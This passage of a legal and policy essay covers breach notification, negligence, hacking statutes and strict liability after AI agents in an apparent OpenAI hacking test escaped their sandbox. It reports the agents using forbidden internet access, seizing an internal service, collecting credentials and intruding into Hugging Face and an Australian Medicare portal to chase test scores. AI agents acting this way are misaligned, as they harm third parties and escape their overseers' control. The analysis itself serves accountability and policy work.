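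These laws work fairly well for people whose data a company holds, once the company knows about the breach. If the July agents had taken personal information about Hugging Face's users, Hugging Face might have had to warn them, even though OpenAI's agents caused the breach. The laws are much less useful for getting the developer to warn the company. The law firm Foley Hoag wrote in an article on Mondaq that it is "not yet clear" whether a company must give notice when its AI system causes a breach at someone else's facility. A developer might have its own duties if an agent brings personal data back to the developer's servers, because the developer then holds the data too. An agent that copies source code or system settings may not trigger breach laws at all.

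Australia's scheme requires an organisation to notify people when unauthorised access to their personal information is likely to cause serious harm. OpenAI said it found no evidence that its agent had accessed personal information, so the scheme probably did not apply. If the agent had taken patient records, the duty to notify would have fallen on Services Australia, which did not learn of the incident until September. If the GDPR had applied, Services Australia's 72 hours to report the breach would have started between September 11, when staff read the email, and September 15, when they confirmed the flaw, not on August 12, when OpenAI discovered the incident.

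OpenAI's email to Services Australia was therefore largely voluntary, at least under reporting and breach laws. Since then the company has adopted a fairly broad standard for such notices. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that, in a September 30 update, OpenAI said it notified third parties when its models got around their security controls, may have impaired an online service, or otherwise harmed their websites or services. This standard covers far more than the state laws do and would clearly include the Medicare portal. But OpenAI can change it at any time and faces no penalty for failing to meet it. It would be a good basis for a legal duty if legislators added a deadline.

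Legislators would also have to decide when that deadline starts. OpenAI needed 54 days to find the Medicare incident, and none of that time counts under the rules in the table. If a company never searches its logs, its deadline may never start, which gives it a reason to avoid an expensive search. OpenAI says its search covers around 50 petabytes of data and uses about 7,000 dedicated graphics processors. Under New York's wording, a company that already has enough evidence cannot delay its report by declining to reach a conclusion, but this does not help when nobody has read the evidence. A stronger rule would require developers to review, within a fixed period, the records of agents that had internet access, and would start the deadline when a reasonable review would have found the problem.

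### Telling the public

Neither state law requires a developer to announce a particular incident to the public, and incident reports under the EU Code go only to authorities. Securities rules can require a listed company to tell investors about a serious breach, but a loss that matters to a small victim may not matter to a large developer's shareholders.

California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that officials can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give those recipients an annual report with anonymised totals, and New York will do something similar from 2028. The California legislature's stated reason for the exemption is that the details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to hide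 an unrepaired flaw for a while, but a weak reason to permanently hide which company had an incident and whom it affected.

Victims may also prefer to keep a breach quiet. In the Australian documents, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. Some of that concern was probably legitimate, since an agency needs time to fix a website and prepare answers for worried patients. But a government also wants to avoid embarrassment, so neither the developer nor the victim should control the timing of disclosure alone. The public got the detailed chronology only because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and the minister released them on November 23.

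### What a victim needs

A warning is most useful if it contains indicators of compromise, which are traces that help a victim recognise an intruder's activity in its own records. They include internet addresses, account names, exact times and the names of files the intruder created. The developer can usually supply these quickly because it has the agent's transcript. OpenAI's email described what its agent had done on the Medicare server and offered a briefing and "supporting evidence". Services Australia still took four days after reading it to confirm the flaw. The agency might have moved faster if OpenAI had attached the evidence and telephoned its security team.

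The victim also has to replace every password and access key the agent saw. It needs the developer's list of these, because the agent may have read some without using them, which leaves few traces in the victim's logs. Some of the credentials may belong to other people, such as the Hugging Face users whose credentials the agents collected in July, and those people need a warning too. The developer should then delete its copies of the credentials, except any sealed as evidence.

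If the agent exploited a flaw in a commercial product, the product's supplier needs to know too, because its other customers have the same weakness. OpenAI gave JFrog such a notice in July. Suppliers usually ask to receive the technical details privately and to have time to prepare a fix before anyone publishes the details. The victim shouldn't have to wait for that fix to hear about the intrusion, because it may be able to switch off the affected service in the meantime.

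Clean-up also costs money. A large company can hire forensic specialists, but a small charity whose website an agent has damaged may have to choose between an investigation and its ordinary work. None of the reporting rules requires the developer to pay. A developer could still set up a fund to reimburse basic costs without admitting fault, and leave larger claims to the courts. If OpenAI paid an illustrative $50,000 each to 100 of the organisations it has notified, the total would be $5 million, or about 10 days of its spending on the log search.

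The Hugging Face case showed that affected organizations also need tools that will help them investigate. By its own account, the company turned to GLM-5.2 only after the safeguards on commercial models had blocked its analysis. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence Security, points out that the attacking agents had no usage restrictions, while safeguards kept the defenders' tools from helping. Diana Kelley of Noma Security criticizes frontier developers for offering legitimate incident responders no verified way around the safeguards, though she doesn't object to the safeguards themselves.

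Verifying responders is difficult in an emergency, because an attacker could easily pose as one and ask for help with the same malicious code. Developers could approve security teams in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the incident, but by then Hugging Face had found another tool. Approved teams would also have to send sensitive evidence to an outside company, which in this case might have been the one whose agents carried out the attack. Kelley therefore recommends that security teams keep a vetted model on their own machines as a backup. That seems wise even if commercial access improves.

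### When waiting is reasonable

Kwon concluded that it is better to share partial information early, and he was right. He told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected. That reason had some merit, because a developer reviewing billions of runs will produce some false alarms, and each one can make an agency shut down a useful service and pay for an unnecessary investigation. A mistaken public accusation would be worse.

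Existing reporting rules allow for incomplete facts. California and New York let developers amend their reports, and under the EU Code, signatories are to record what they do not yet know. A first notice to a victim could likewise consist of the date, the affected system, a telephone number and a clear statement that the company is still investigating. A company can easily justify spending a few hours checking that the right organisation gets the message, but a 29-day wait is much harder to defend, especially when the victim could have helped establish the facts from its own logs.

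Delay also leaves the victim exposed to other attackers. If a criminal had a 1% chance each day of finding the flaw in the Medicare portal (an invented figure), the chance would be about 5% over five days and about 25% over 29 days. An unpatched flaw is therefore a reason to tell the victim quickly, and to keep the details from the public until the victim or the supplier has fixed it. Police may ask for a delay so that a suspect doesn't destroy evidence, but that reason is weak when the attacker is the developer's own agent and the developer already holds the transcripts.

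Companies may also fear that claimants will treat a report as a confession. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. Lawmakers could reduce the fear by barring claimants from using the report itself to prove fault but letting them use the underlying records.

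Australia may be among the first countries to write such rules in response to an incident. After the Medicare breach, the government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and began reviewing its IT and cybersecurity systems and considering whether the intrusion broke Australian law. It has also been considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. Dedicated AI safety legislation could follow in 2027. If that legislation copied the Californian definitions, it would not cover a repeat of the Medicare breach. An Australian law would have to cover intrusions that injure nobody and require a foreign developer to warn the organisation whose systems its agent entered.

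## Suing a developer under existing law

Even a victim that gets a prompt warning has to pay for its own clean-up unless the developer offers to. If the developer refuses, the victim can sue, most likely for negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts compensate that kind of harm.

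Hugging Face has not brought such a claim, but its case is a useful example because so many of the facts are public. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil notes that the usual practical obstacles are missing, because OpenAI has identified itself, has described in writing its decision to weaken the models' safeguards, and can afford to pay.

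### Duty and foreseeability

Duty is probably the easiest element to establish in California, where people and companies must generally take ordinary care not to injure others. Courts make exceptions only for clear policy reasons. OpenAI also created the risk, which puts it in a weaker position than a bystander who failed to prevent harm.

In English law, much depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. According to an analysis of English law on Mondaq, OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" but expects similar ones to become more common. The analysis raises the question of whether this means that the first escape was unforeseeable and only later ones will give rise to a duty. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise expects the next organisation in this position to find it harder to plead ignorance.

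If the courts accepted that reasoning, the first victim would have to bear its own loss. But courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not its exact details. By July 7, OpenAI's staff had seen agents in hacking tests use internet access they weren't supposed to have and take control of an internal service. The staff could readily have foreseen that such agents might break into somebody else's computer.

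### The Hand formula

A defendant breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken in its position. US lawyers often explain this with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard, and Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant on it. He compared the burden of the precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Reasonable care requires the precaution if *B < P × L*. If the precaution would only reduce the probability of an accident, *P* is the size of that reduction.

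Suppose pausing a test costs a developer $2 million and cuts the chance of a serious break-in from 5% to 1%.

| | If the loss would be $100 million | If the loss would be $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a pause | $5 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss with a pause | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| Expected saving | $4 million | $0.8 million |
| Cost of the pause | $2 million | $2 million |
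| Does reasonable care require it? | Yes | No |

The answer changes when the loss reaches $50 million, because 4% of $50 million is $2 million.

The formula counts outsiders' losses as well as the developer's own. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Foley Hoag quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called the costs a laboratory's test imposes on third parties "a classic externality".

A developer that can justify refusing a pause may still be negligent if it skips a cheaper precaution. Suppose that asking other teams what they have seen would take a day, cost $100,000 and cut the chance of a break-in from 5% to 3%. Even if a break-in would cause only $20 million in losses, asking would reduce the expected loss by $400,000, so reasonable care would require the developer to ask.

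Nobody could have put reliable numbers on these risks in July, and jurors don't usually do this arithmetic. They decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. The formula still helps identify the evidence that matters, such as how likely the harm looked at the time, how bad it could have been and how great a burden waiting would have been.

### Was the July 7 restart negligent?

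Weil thinks Hugging Face could have difficulty proving a breach of duty. In his view, its best argument is that OpenAI acted unreasonably when it relaxed the models' safeguards, but he isn't sure this was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew at the time and the benefits of testing a less restricted model. OpenAI had written rules forbidding such conduct, trained its models to follow them, and isolated the test environment. A claimant would have to establish what reasonable care means in training and containing a frontier model when developers cannot verify that a model is aligned.

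Others see the escapes as an ordinary failure of care. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies would like enforcers to treat "Who is liable?" as a new and exceptionally complex question. They argue that the escapes were foreseeable and note that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for certain workloads. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

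The two sides are partly discussing different decisions. Weil wrote within days of OpenAI's first public statement, which did not mention the alerts of June 27 and July 5. He considered whether OpenAI should have switched off safeguards for a hacking test, and he may well be right that doing so was defensible. Restarting the test on July 7, two days after staff found that agents had taken control of a shared service, is much harder to defend. A jury could decide whether OpenAI should have investigated further first without needing a theory of alignment.

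OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the flaws it found and that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, and some jurors might find that reasonable. However, courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so what the team saw in May could count against OpenAI even if the July leaders never heard about it. Those leaders could also have asked around with little effort.

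Common practice is evidence of what reasonable care requires, so OpenAI's defence that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge is relevant to negligence, but it doesn't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios that could have received the forecast. Radios were not yet standard on tugs, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new safety devices.

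On the public record, the case for negligence in the restart looks fairly strong. Weil's difficulty would return if a developer stopped at the first alert, investigated properly, made sound repairs and still suffered an escape. A victim of that escape might have no negligence claim, which is one reason Weil proposes liability without fault, which the next section discusses.

### Proving that the breach caused the harm

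The claimant then has to show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and how hard that is depends on which breach it alleges. If it alleges the July 7 restart, the causal link is short, because the relevant runs began that day and the break-in followed four days later. If it alleges the failure to follow up on what the team saw in May, it must also show that following up would have changed the July runs. The slow response to the July 19 alert did no harm to Hugging Face, which had cut off the agents' access on July 13.

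A developer might also argue that its agent made its own choice and that this broke the chain of causation, as an unforeseeable crime by a third person sometimes does. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred the defence that AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. The rule covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The claimant must still prove carelessness, and the developer can still dispute foreseeability or argue that someone else, including the victim, was at fault.

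### Financial losses

People can generally recover compensation for injuries and damaged property under negligence law. Purely financial losses are much harder to recover, because a single careless act can cost thousands of businesses money and courts worry about liability with no obvious limit. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the area.

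The English case *Spartan Steel* (1973) shows how small the difference can be between losses a claimant can recover and losses it cannot. A contractor carelessly cut a factory's power cable. The factory owner recovered the value of the metal damaged in the furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the lost profit on further batches it could not start without power.

A start-up that lost a contract because Hugging Face was offline would be in much the same position as the Californian businesses and would probably recover nothing. Hugging Face has a better claim because the agents entered its machines and altered one of its private code repositories. It could argue that this damaged its property and that the cost of rebuilding machines and hiring specialists followed from the damage. But courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property, and it is not easy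 to show that a server was damaged if it works perfectly once somebody reinstalls its software.

Hugging Face might avoid the problem by suing for breach of contract, since contract claims routinely cover financial loss and don't normally require proof of carelessness. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so the two presumably had some agreement. The claim would depend on that agreement's terms, which may limit what either side can recover.

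### When the developer has the evidence

Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can usually demand relevant documents and testimony from the other, a process called discovery. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told NPR that California's suit might produce a fuller account of what happened at OpenAI. Detrow and Myrow (2026) cautioned in the same broadcast, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

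Discovery can still be slow and hard-fought. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. A small company would have less power than a state to insist on disclosure.

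Courts can also infer carelessness from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The classic case is *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show what anyone inside had done wrong, but the court accepted that barrels do not normally fall out of windows without carelessness. In California, the claimant must show that such accidents ordinarily happen only through negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and that the claimant did not cause it. The defendant must then produce evidence that it was careful.

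OpenAI trained the models, ran the test and owned the environment, so a plaintiff could show control fairly easily, although OpenAI could point to flaws in its supplier's software and in Hugging Face's systems. It would be harder to show that agents ordinarily escape only when somebody has been careless. If Weil is right that a substantial risk remains even when developers take reasonable precautions, an escape alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Engineers who regard the July incident as an ordinary design failure would be much readier to infer carelessness from it.

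Hugging Face may not need the doctrine, because OpenAI has published so much about its own mistakes. The doctrine would be more useful against a developer that had published nothing, if the victim could identify whose agent had attacked it.

### Why an agent is not an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them carefully. Weil writes that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable without proof that it had been careless.

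Vicarious liability transfers liability for somebody else's legal wrong. It doesn't fit an AI agent, which cannot commit a legal wrong because it is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care. American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the claimant has to look for fault in the user's own conduct.

Weil considers what would happen if lawmakers changed this. He explains that a nightclub is liable when a bouncer is too rough at the door, but not when the bouncer leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The July agents were more like the first bouncer, since they were pursuing a high score on the test OpenAI had given them, so OpenAI would probably have been liable. But if an agent pursued an unintended goal acquired in training, Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability. That seems perverse, because such an agent would be more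 alarming than one that cheats on a test. Cases would also depend on why a model misbehaved, which is about the hardest thing to prove.

If the staff who let the run continue on June 27 or restarted it on July 7 were careless, OpenAI is vicariously liable for their carelessness. A claimant wouldn't have to identify the individual, only to show that somebody acting for the company had failed to take reasonable care.

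### Laws against hacking

Mishcon de Reya writes that if a person had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, they would probably have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue, typically if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Its main hacking offence covers anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Another provision covers reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the intrusion, or even to have known about it before July 20. The CFAA also expressly bars lawsuits over negligent software design.

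The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises the same problem. Under section 1, a person commits an offence only if they intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. The analysis on Mondaq emphasises that an AI model is not a "person" under English law. A company is, so prosecutors could charge the developer, but they would still have to prove intent and knowledge. Section 3 covers recklessly impairing a computer, but only if the person knows that the act is unauthorised.

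Mishcon de Reya therefore sees a possible gap in the law, and asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of real-world cyber harm. Recklessness would be the safer standard, because a crime of negligence could expose engineers to prosecution for honest mistakes. Neither offence would help victims much, since they cannot sue under the Computer Misuse Act.

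These laws would fit better if staff had seen an agent inside a third party's system and let it carry on. The developer could not then say that nobody knew, and prosecutors might argue that they intended the access to continue.

### The lawsuits over the 2026 incidents

No victim of an escaped agent is publicly known to have sued for its losses. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, although he fears the spread of attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of LASST, told WIRED that his group acted because Hugging Face had not, and that there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. Hugging Face is also working with OpenAI on security, which gives it a reason to avoid a legal dispute.

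Three cases address the incidents in other ways.

| Claimant | Main legal grounds | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| LASST, suit of September 29 | Unfair competition, based partly on California's computer-access law | An injunction and legal fees |
| Florida, suit of June 1 and motion of September 28 | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance | A temporary injunction under the motion; penalties and damages in the main suit |
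| California, suit of November 16 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | An injunction, civil penalties and other court orders |

LASST's case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The case relies on a California law that forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. A computer's owner can sue under that law, but LASST didn't own any of the computers. It is therefore suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property themselves.

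LASST claims a loss of dozens of staff hours, diverted from other projects to briefings on the incident. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided the organisation had not done the work merely to prepare for a lawsuit. Private claimants can't recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law in any case, so LASST could not have used it to win compensation for Hugging Face.

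Proving knowledge is the bigger obstacle. Lotz reports that LASST alleges OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation. OpenAI's publications suggest that staff overlooked or misunderstood the signs, which is carelessness, though internal messages could show something worse. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming the AI, but it may not help much here because LASST still has to prove that a person had the knowledge the offence requires.

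The word "knowingly" also weakens one of the orders LASST wants, which would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. OpenAI could argue that nothing it did in July would have breached such an order. LASST also wants an order against unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public. That order could cover careless testing, but a judge would need to spell out what OpenAI must do differently.

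Florida's attorney general has made a more specific request, asking the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. The motion cites the Hugging Face attack, but it is part of a case that began before the attack and mainly concerns ChatGPT's safety for the public. The case includes negligence and strict liability claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), so it may produce rulings that future victims can use. However, a ruling about people who chose to use ChatGPT might not apply to a company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

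California faces fewer obstacles than LASST because its attorney general can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having suffered a loss. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests, which it could prove without showing that anyone intended the intrusion. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the money sought as damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties, which go to public funds and would not automatically go to Hugging Face. The usual maximum is $2,500 per violation. The total would be $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, but it could be far higher if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled.

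### The EU's new product liability rules

People in the EU will soon also be able to sue under the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the claimant can't prove carelessness. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding this, courts can consider whether the product can keep learning after its sale and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements.

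The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive, which did not mention software, still governs earlier products.

Suppose a consumer buys an AI agent in 2027 and it deletes her family photographs. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her computer's records, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for its trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to comply, if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, or if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

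The developer might instead hand over millions of words of transcripts that the claimant cannot understand. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, and she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect. It can presume a causal link in the same way. The developer can rebut these presumptions, but it then has to explain its own model, which it is much better placed to do than she is.

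Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, even if the attack had happened in Europe in 2027, because only individuals can claim. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss.

A company is also not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This defence could cover internal testing, including that of OpenAI's unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but OpenAI could argue that the version it tested, without the usual safeguards, was a different product. "Putting into service" includes the first commercial use of an unsold product within the EU, so a claimant might argue that staff use at a European office qualifies. That argument would not apply to a model that the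 developer had used only in the United States.

EU member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. A claimant has to check whether the relevant country has done so, because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. If the country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, but that law may still not support the claim.

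National laws can also differ on a defence that is especially important for frontier models. By default, a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The directive lets states remove this defence under certain conditions, and Finland and Luxembourg already excluded it under the 1985 rules. Where it remains available, a developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed its model's dangerous tendencies. Internal warnings like those OpenAI's staff received in May and June would make that argument much harder to believe.

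## Liability without fault, insurance and losses too large to pay

A developer that takes reasonable care and still loses control of an agent is not negligent, so anyone the agent harms may recover nothing. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, and Weil argues that they should also apply it to frontier AI development. Even if courts agreed, victims could collect only what the developer had, and the worst losses might exceed the value of any company.

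### From a burst reservoir to "abnormally dangerous" activities

The rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, an English mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors failed to seal old mine shafts beneath it, and the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless, but he had to pay. The judges reasoned that anyone who keeps something on their land likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which English courts now take to mean extraordinary and unusual ones.

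The rule in Rylands v Fletcher would be of little help to claimants in England when an agent leaves its sandbox, even though this resembles the escape of water in that case. English courts treat the rule as protecting interests in land, and an agent that copies code from a company's servers does not affect the company's land.

The rule has grown further in the United States. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises US common law in its Restatements, which do not bind courts but often persuade them. The first version (1938) applied strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities, meaning those that were not in common usage and carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate. The commentary gave aviation as an example, so an activity can evidently leave the category as it becomes safer and more familiar.

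The Second Restatement (1977) changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" and replaced the two conditions with six factors for a judge to weigh, none of which is decisive on its own.

| Factor | Application to hacking tests like those of July |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Agents escaped more than once, though most runs harmed no outsider |
| Harm likely to be great | Modest in July, but potentially enormous if agents attacked a power grid |
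| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed, because many engineers think better design would have prevented the breach |
| Not a matter of common usage | Few companies train such models or run such tests |
| Unsuitable location | Favours liability if the developer used a networked cluster when an isolated one would have done |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Weighs against liability, because the tests can reveal dangerous abilities before release |

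The Third Restatement (2010) went back to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's value and location no longer count. "Physical harm" covers bodily injury and property damage, so a victim with purely financial losses would face the same difficulty as in a negligence claim.

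### Weil's case, and why July is an awkward example

Weil compares frontier developers to people who keep wild animals. The owner of a tiger pays if it mauls a neighbour, however good the fence was, because a tiger stays dangerous under reasonable care. He thinks OpenAI's July precautions failed even though they were not obviously careless, and that strict liability is meant for substantial risks that remain despite reasonable precautions. Strict liability would also apply during internal testing, whereas most AI regulation starts when a company releases a model. Because the developer would pay for harm arising at any stage, it would look for the stage where reducing the risk costs least.

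OpenAI may well have been careless when it restarted the tests on July 7. If ordinary care would have prevented the breach, the breach is weak evidence that care is not enough. A US appeals court reasoned similarly in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago. The court refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable for shipping the chemical, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness.

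Weil's argument is more convincing as a forecast about the next few models than as a description of what went wrong in July. OpenAI's testers were still finding unknown flaws in the autumn, after the company had hardened its systems, and OpenAI expects future models to find more.

The law on domestic animals suggests a middle course. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous. A court or legislature could likewise make a developer strictly liable for a model once staff had seen it, or a closely related model, get around its controls. Under that rule, OpenAI would have been strictly liable from late May. But the rule would reward developers for not looking for such behavior, unless "reason to know" covered whatever a proper search would have found.

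### How many tests to run

The legal economist Steven Shavell set out the main economic argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Negligence law and strict liability can both lead a company to take reasonable care each time it does something risky, but only strict liability gives it a financial reason to consider the remaining harm when deciding how often to do it. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for that harm.

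Suppose a developer can run up to five batches of hacking tests. It learns less from each batch than from the one before, so each is worth less to it. Even if the developer takes reasonable care, each batch causes $40,000 of expected harm to outsiders.

| Batch | Value to the developer | Expected harm to outsiders | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | $70,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
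| 3 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $40,000 | −$20,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $40,000 | −$30,000 |

A careful developer owes no damages under negligence, so it runs all five batches because each is worth something to it, and society's net gain is $50,000. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm and stops after three batches, which raises the net gain to $100,000.

A court could hold that running the fourth batch was negligent, but courts rarely do this because they would have to know how much each batch was worth. It is much easier for them to ask whether somebody should have turned on a monitor.

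Shavell's argument also implies that potential victims who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid exposure to the risk. Strict liability therefore works best where victims can do little to protect themselves. That describes a hospital patient whose records an agent deletes better than it describes a company that leaves working passwords on the public internet.

### Objections to strict liability

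Hundreds of millions of people use AI, so a developer would surely argue that it is in common usage. Weil's side could reply that only a handful of companies train frontier models, but the commentary to the Third Restatement treats electric wires and gas mains, which reach almost every home, as common even though a single company may operate them. An everyday chatbot looks rather like the gas supply, unlike a hacking test that runs tens of thousands of agents with the usual filters off. Strict liability is easier to defend for such tests than for everything a frontier developer does.

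It is harder to prove who caused a harm when several parties shaped what an agent did. A developer trains the model, another company connects it to tools, a customer gives it a goal, and the victim may have left a security gap. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still prove who caused the harm. This objection to strict liability is weak in cases like the one in July, where one company played nearly every role. It is much stronger for a model that anyone can download and alter, because the original developer may have no record of the attack and no way to stop it.

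The table's figures can illustrate the objection about lost benefits. Suppose each batch of tests also gives outsiders $25,000 of benefit, perhaps because software companies repair the flaws it finds. The fourth batch is then worth running, with a total value of $45,000 and an expected harm of $40,000. A strictly liable developer would still refuse to run it, because it pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit. The best reply is to pay the developer for the outside benefit. With a grant of $25,000 per batch, it would run the fourth batch and correctly stop before the fifth. However, governments may not pay such grants, and a developer with paying customers already collects a good part of the benefit it creates.

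The strongest objection to strict liability is that it could make developers hide incidents. Under strict liability, many of the notices OpenAI has sent to affected organisations would have nearly amounted to offers to pay. Some recipients would never have discovered the incidents without being notified.

Negligence law gives a company reason to avoid investigating or writing things down, because the most damaging documents are those that show what its staff knew. Under strict liability those documents matter much less, but the company has reason to hide that the AI agent was its own. Lawmakers can deter that kind of concealment more easily, because they can require a short notice to the victim and set the penalty for concealment well above the damages. Without such a rule, strict liability could leave some victims worse off than they are now.

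### When the loss is larger than the company

Suppose a year of frontier development carries a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, for an expected loss of $1 billion. A developer worth $50 billion can pay no more than that in damages, so its expected liability is only 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million. A party that cannot pay the full damages a court could award is called judgment-proof.

Suppose a $200 million precaution would halve the risk. It would save society $500 million in expected losses, so the developer ought to buy it. But it would save the developer only $25 million, so a developer considering only its own money would turn it down.

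On these numbers, negligence law gives a developer a slightly stronger incentive to buy the precaution, but still not a strong enough one. A developer that buys it has taken reasonable care and is not liable, so it saves the full $50 million instead of half, which is still only a quarter of the precaution's price.

Under strict liability, the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $400 billion to lose. The company's market value is a poor guide to whether it has that much, because its shares would probably collapse after it caused a catastrophe, before anyone could collect. A developer could also run its riskiest tests through a subsidiary with few assets. Courts usually don't hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary's debts unless the parent has abused the arrangement.

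The arithmetic leaves out executives' other reasons to be careful. They may fear prison or disgrace, and presumably most would rather not cause a disaster. But these motives exist with or without civil liability. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why making liability strict doesn't solve the problem of a company having too little to lose.

### Punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen

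Courts award compensatory damages to make up for a victim's loss and punitive damages to punish and deter. Weil proposes using punitive damages to charge developers for catastrophic risks while they can still pay. A developer whose agents caused harm small enough to compensate would pay for that harm, plus an amount reflecting the uninsurable risk it had taken.

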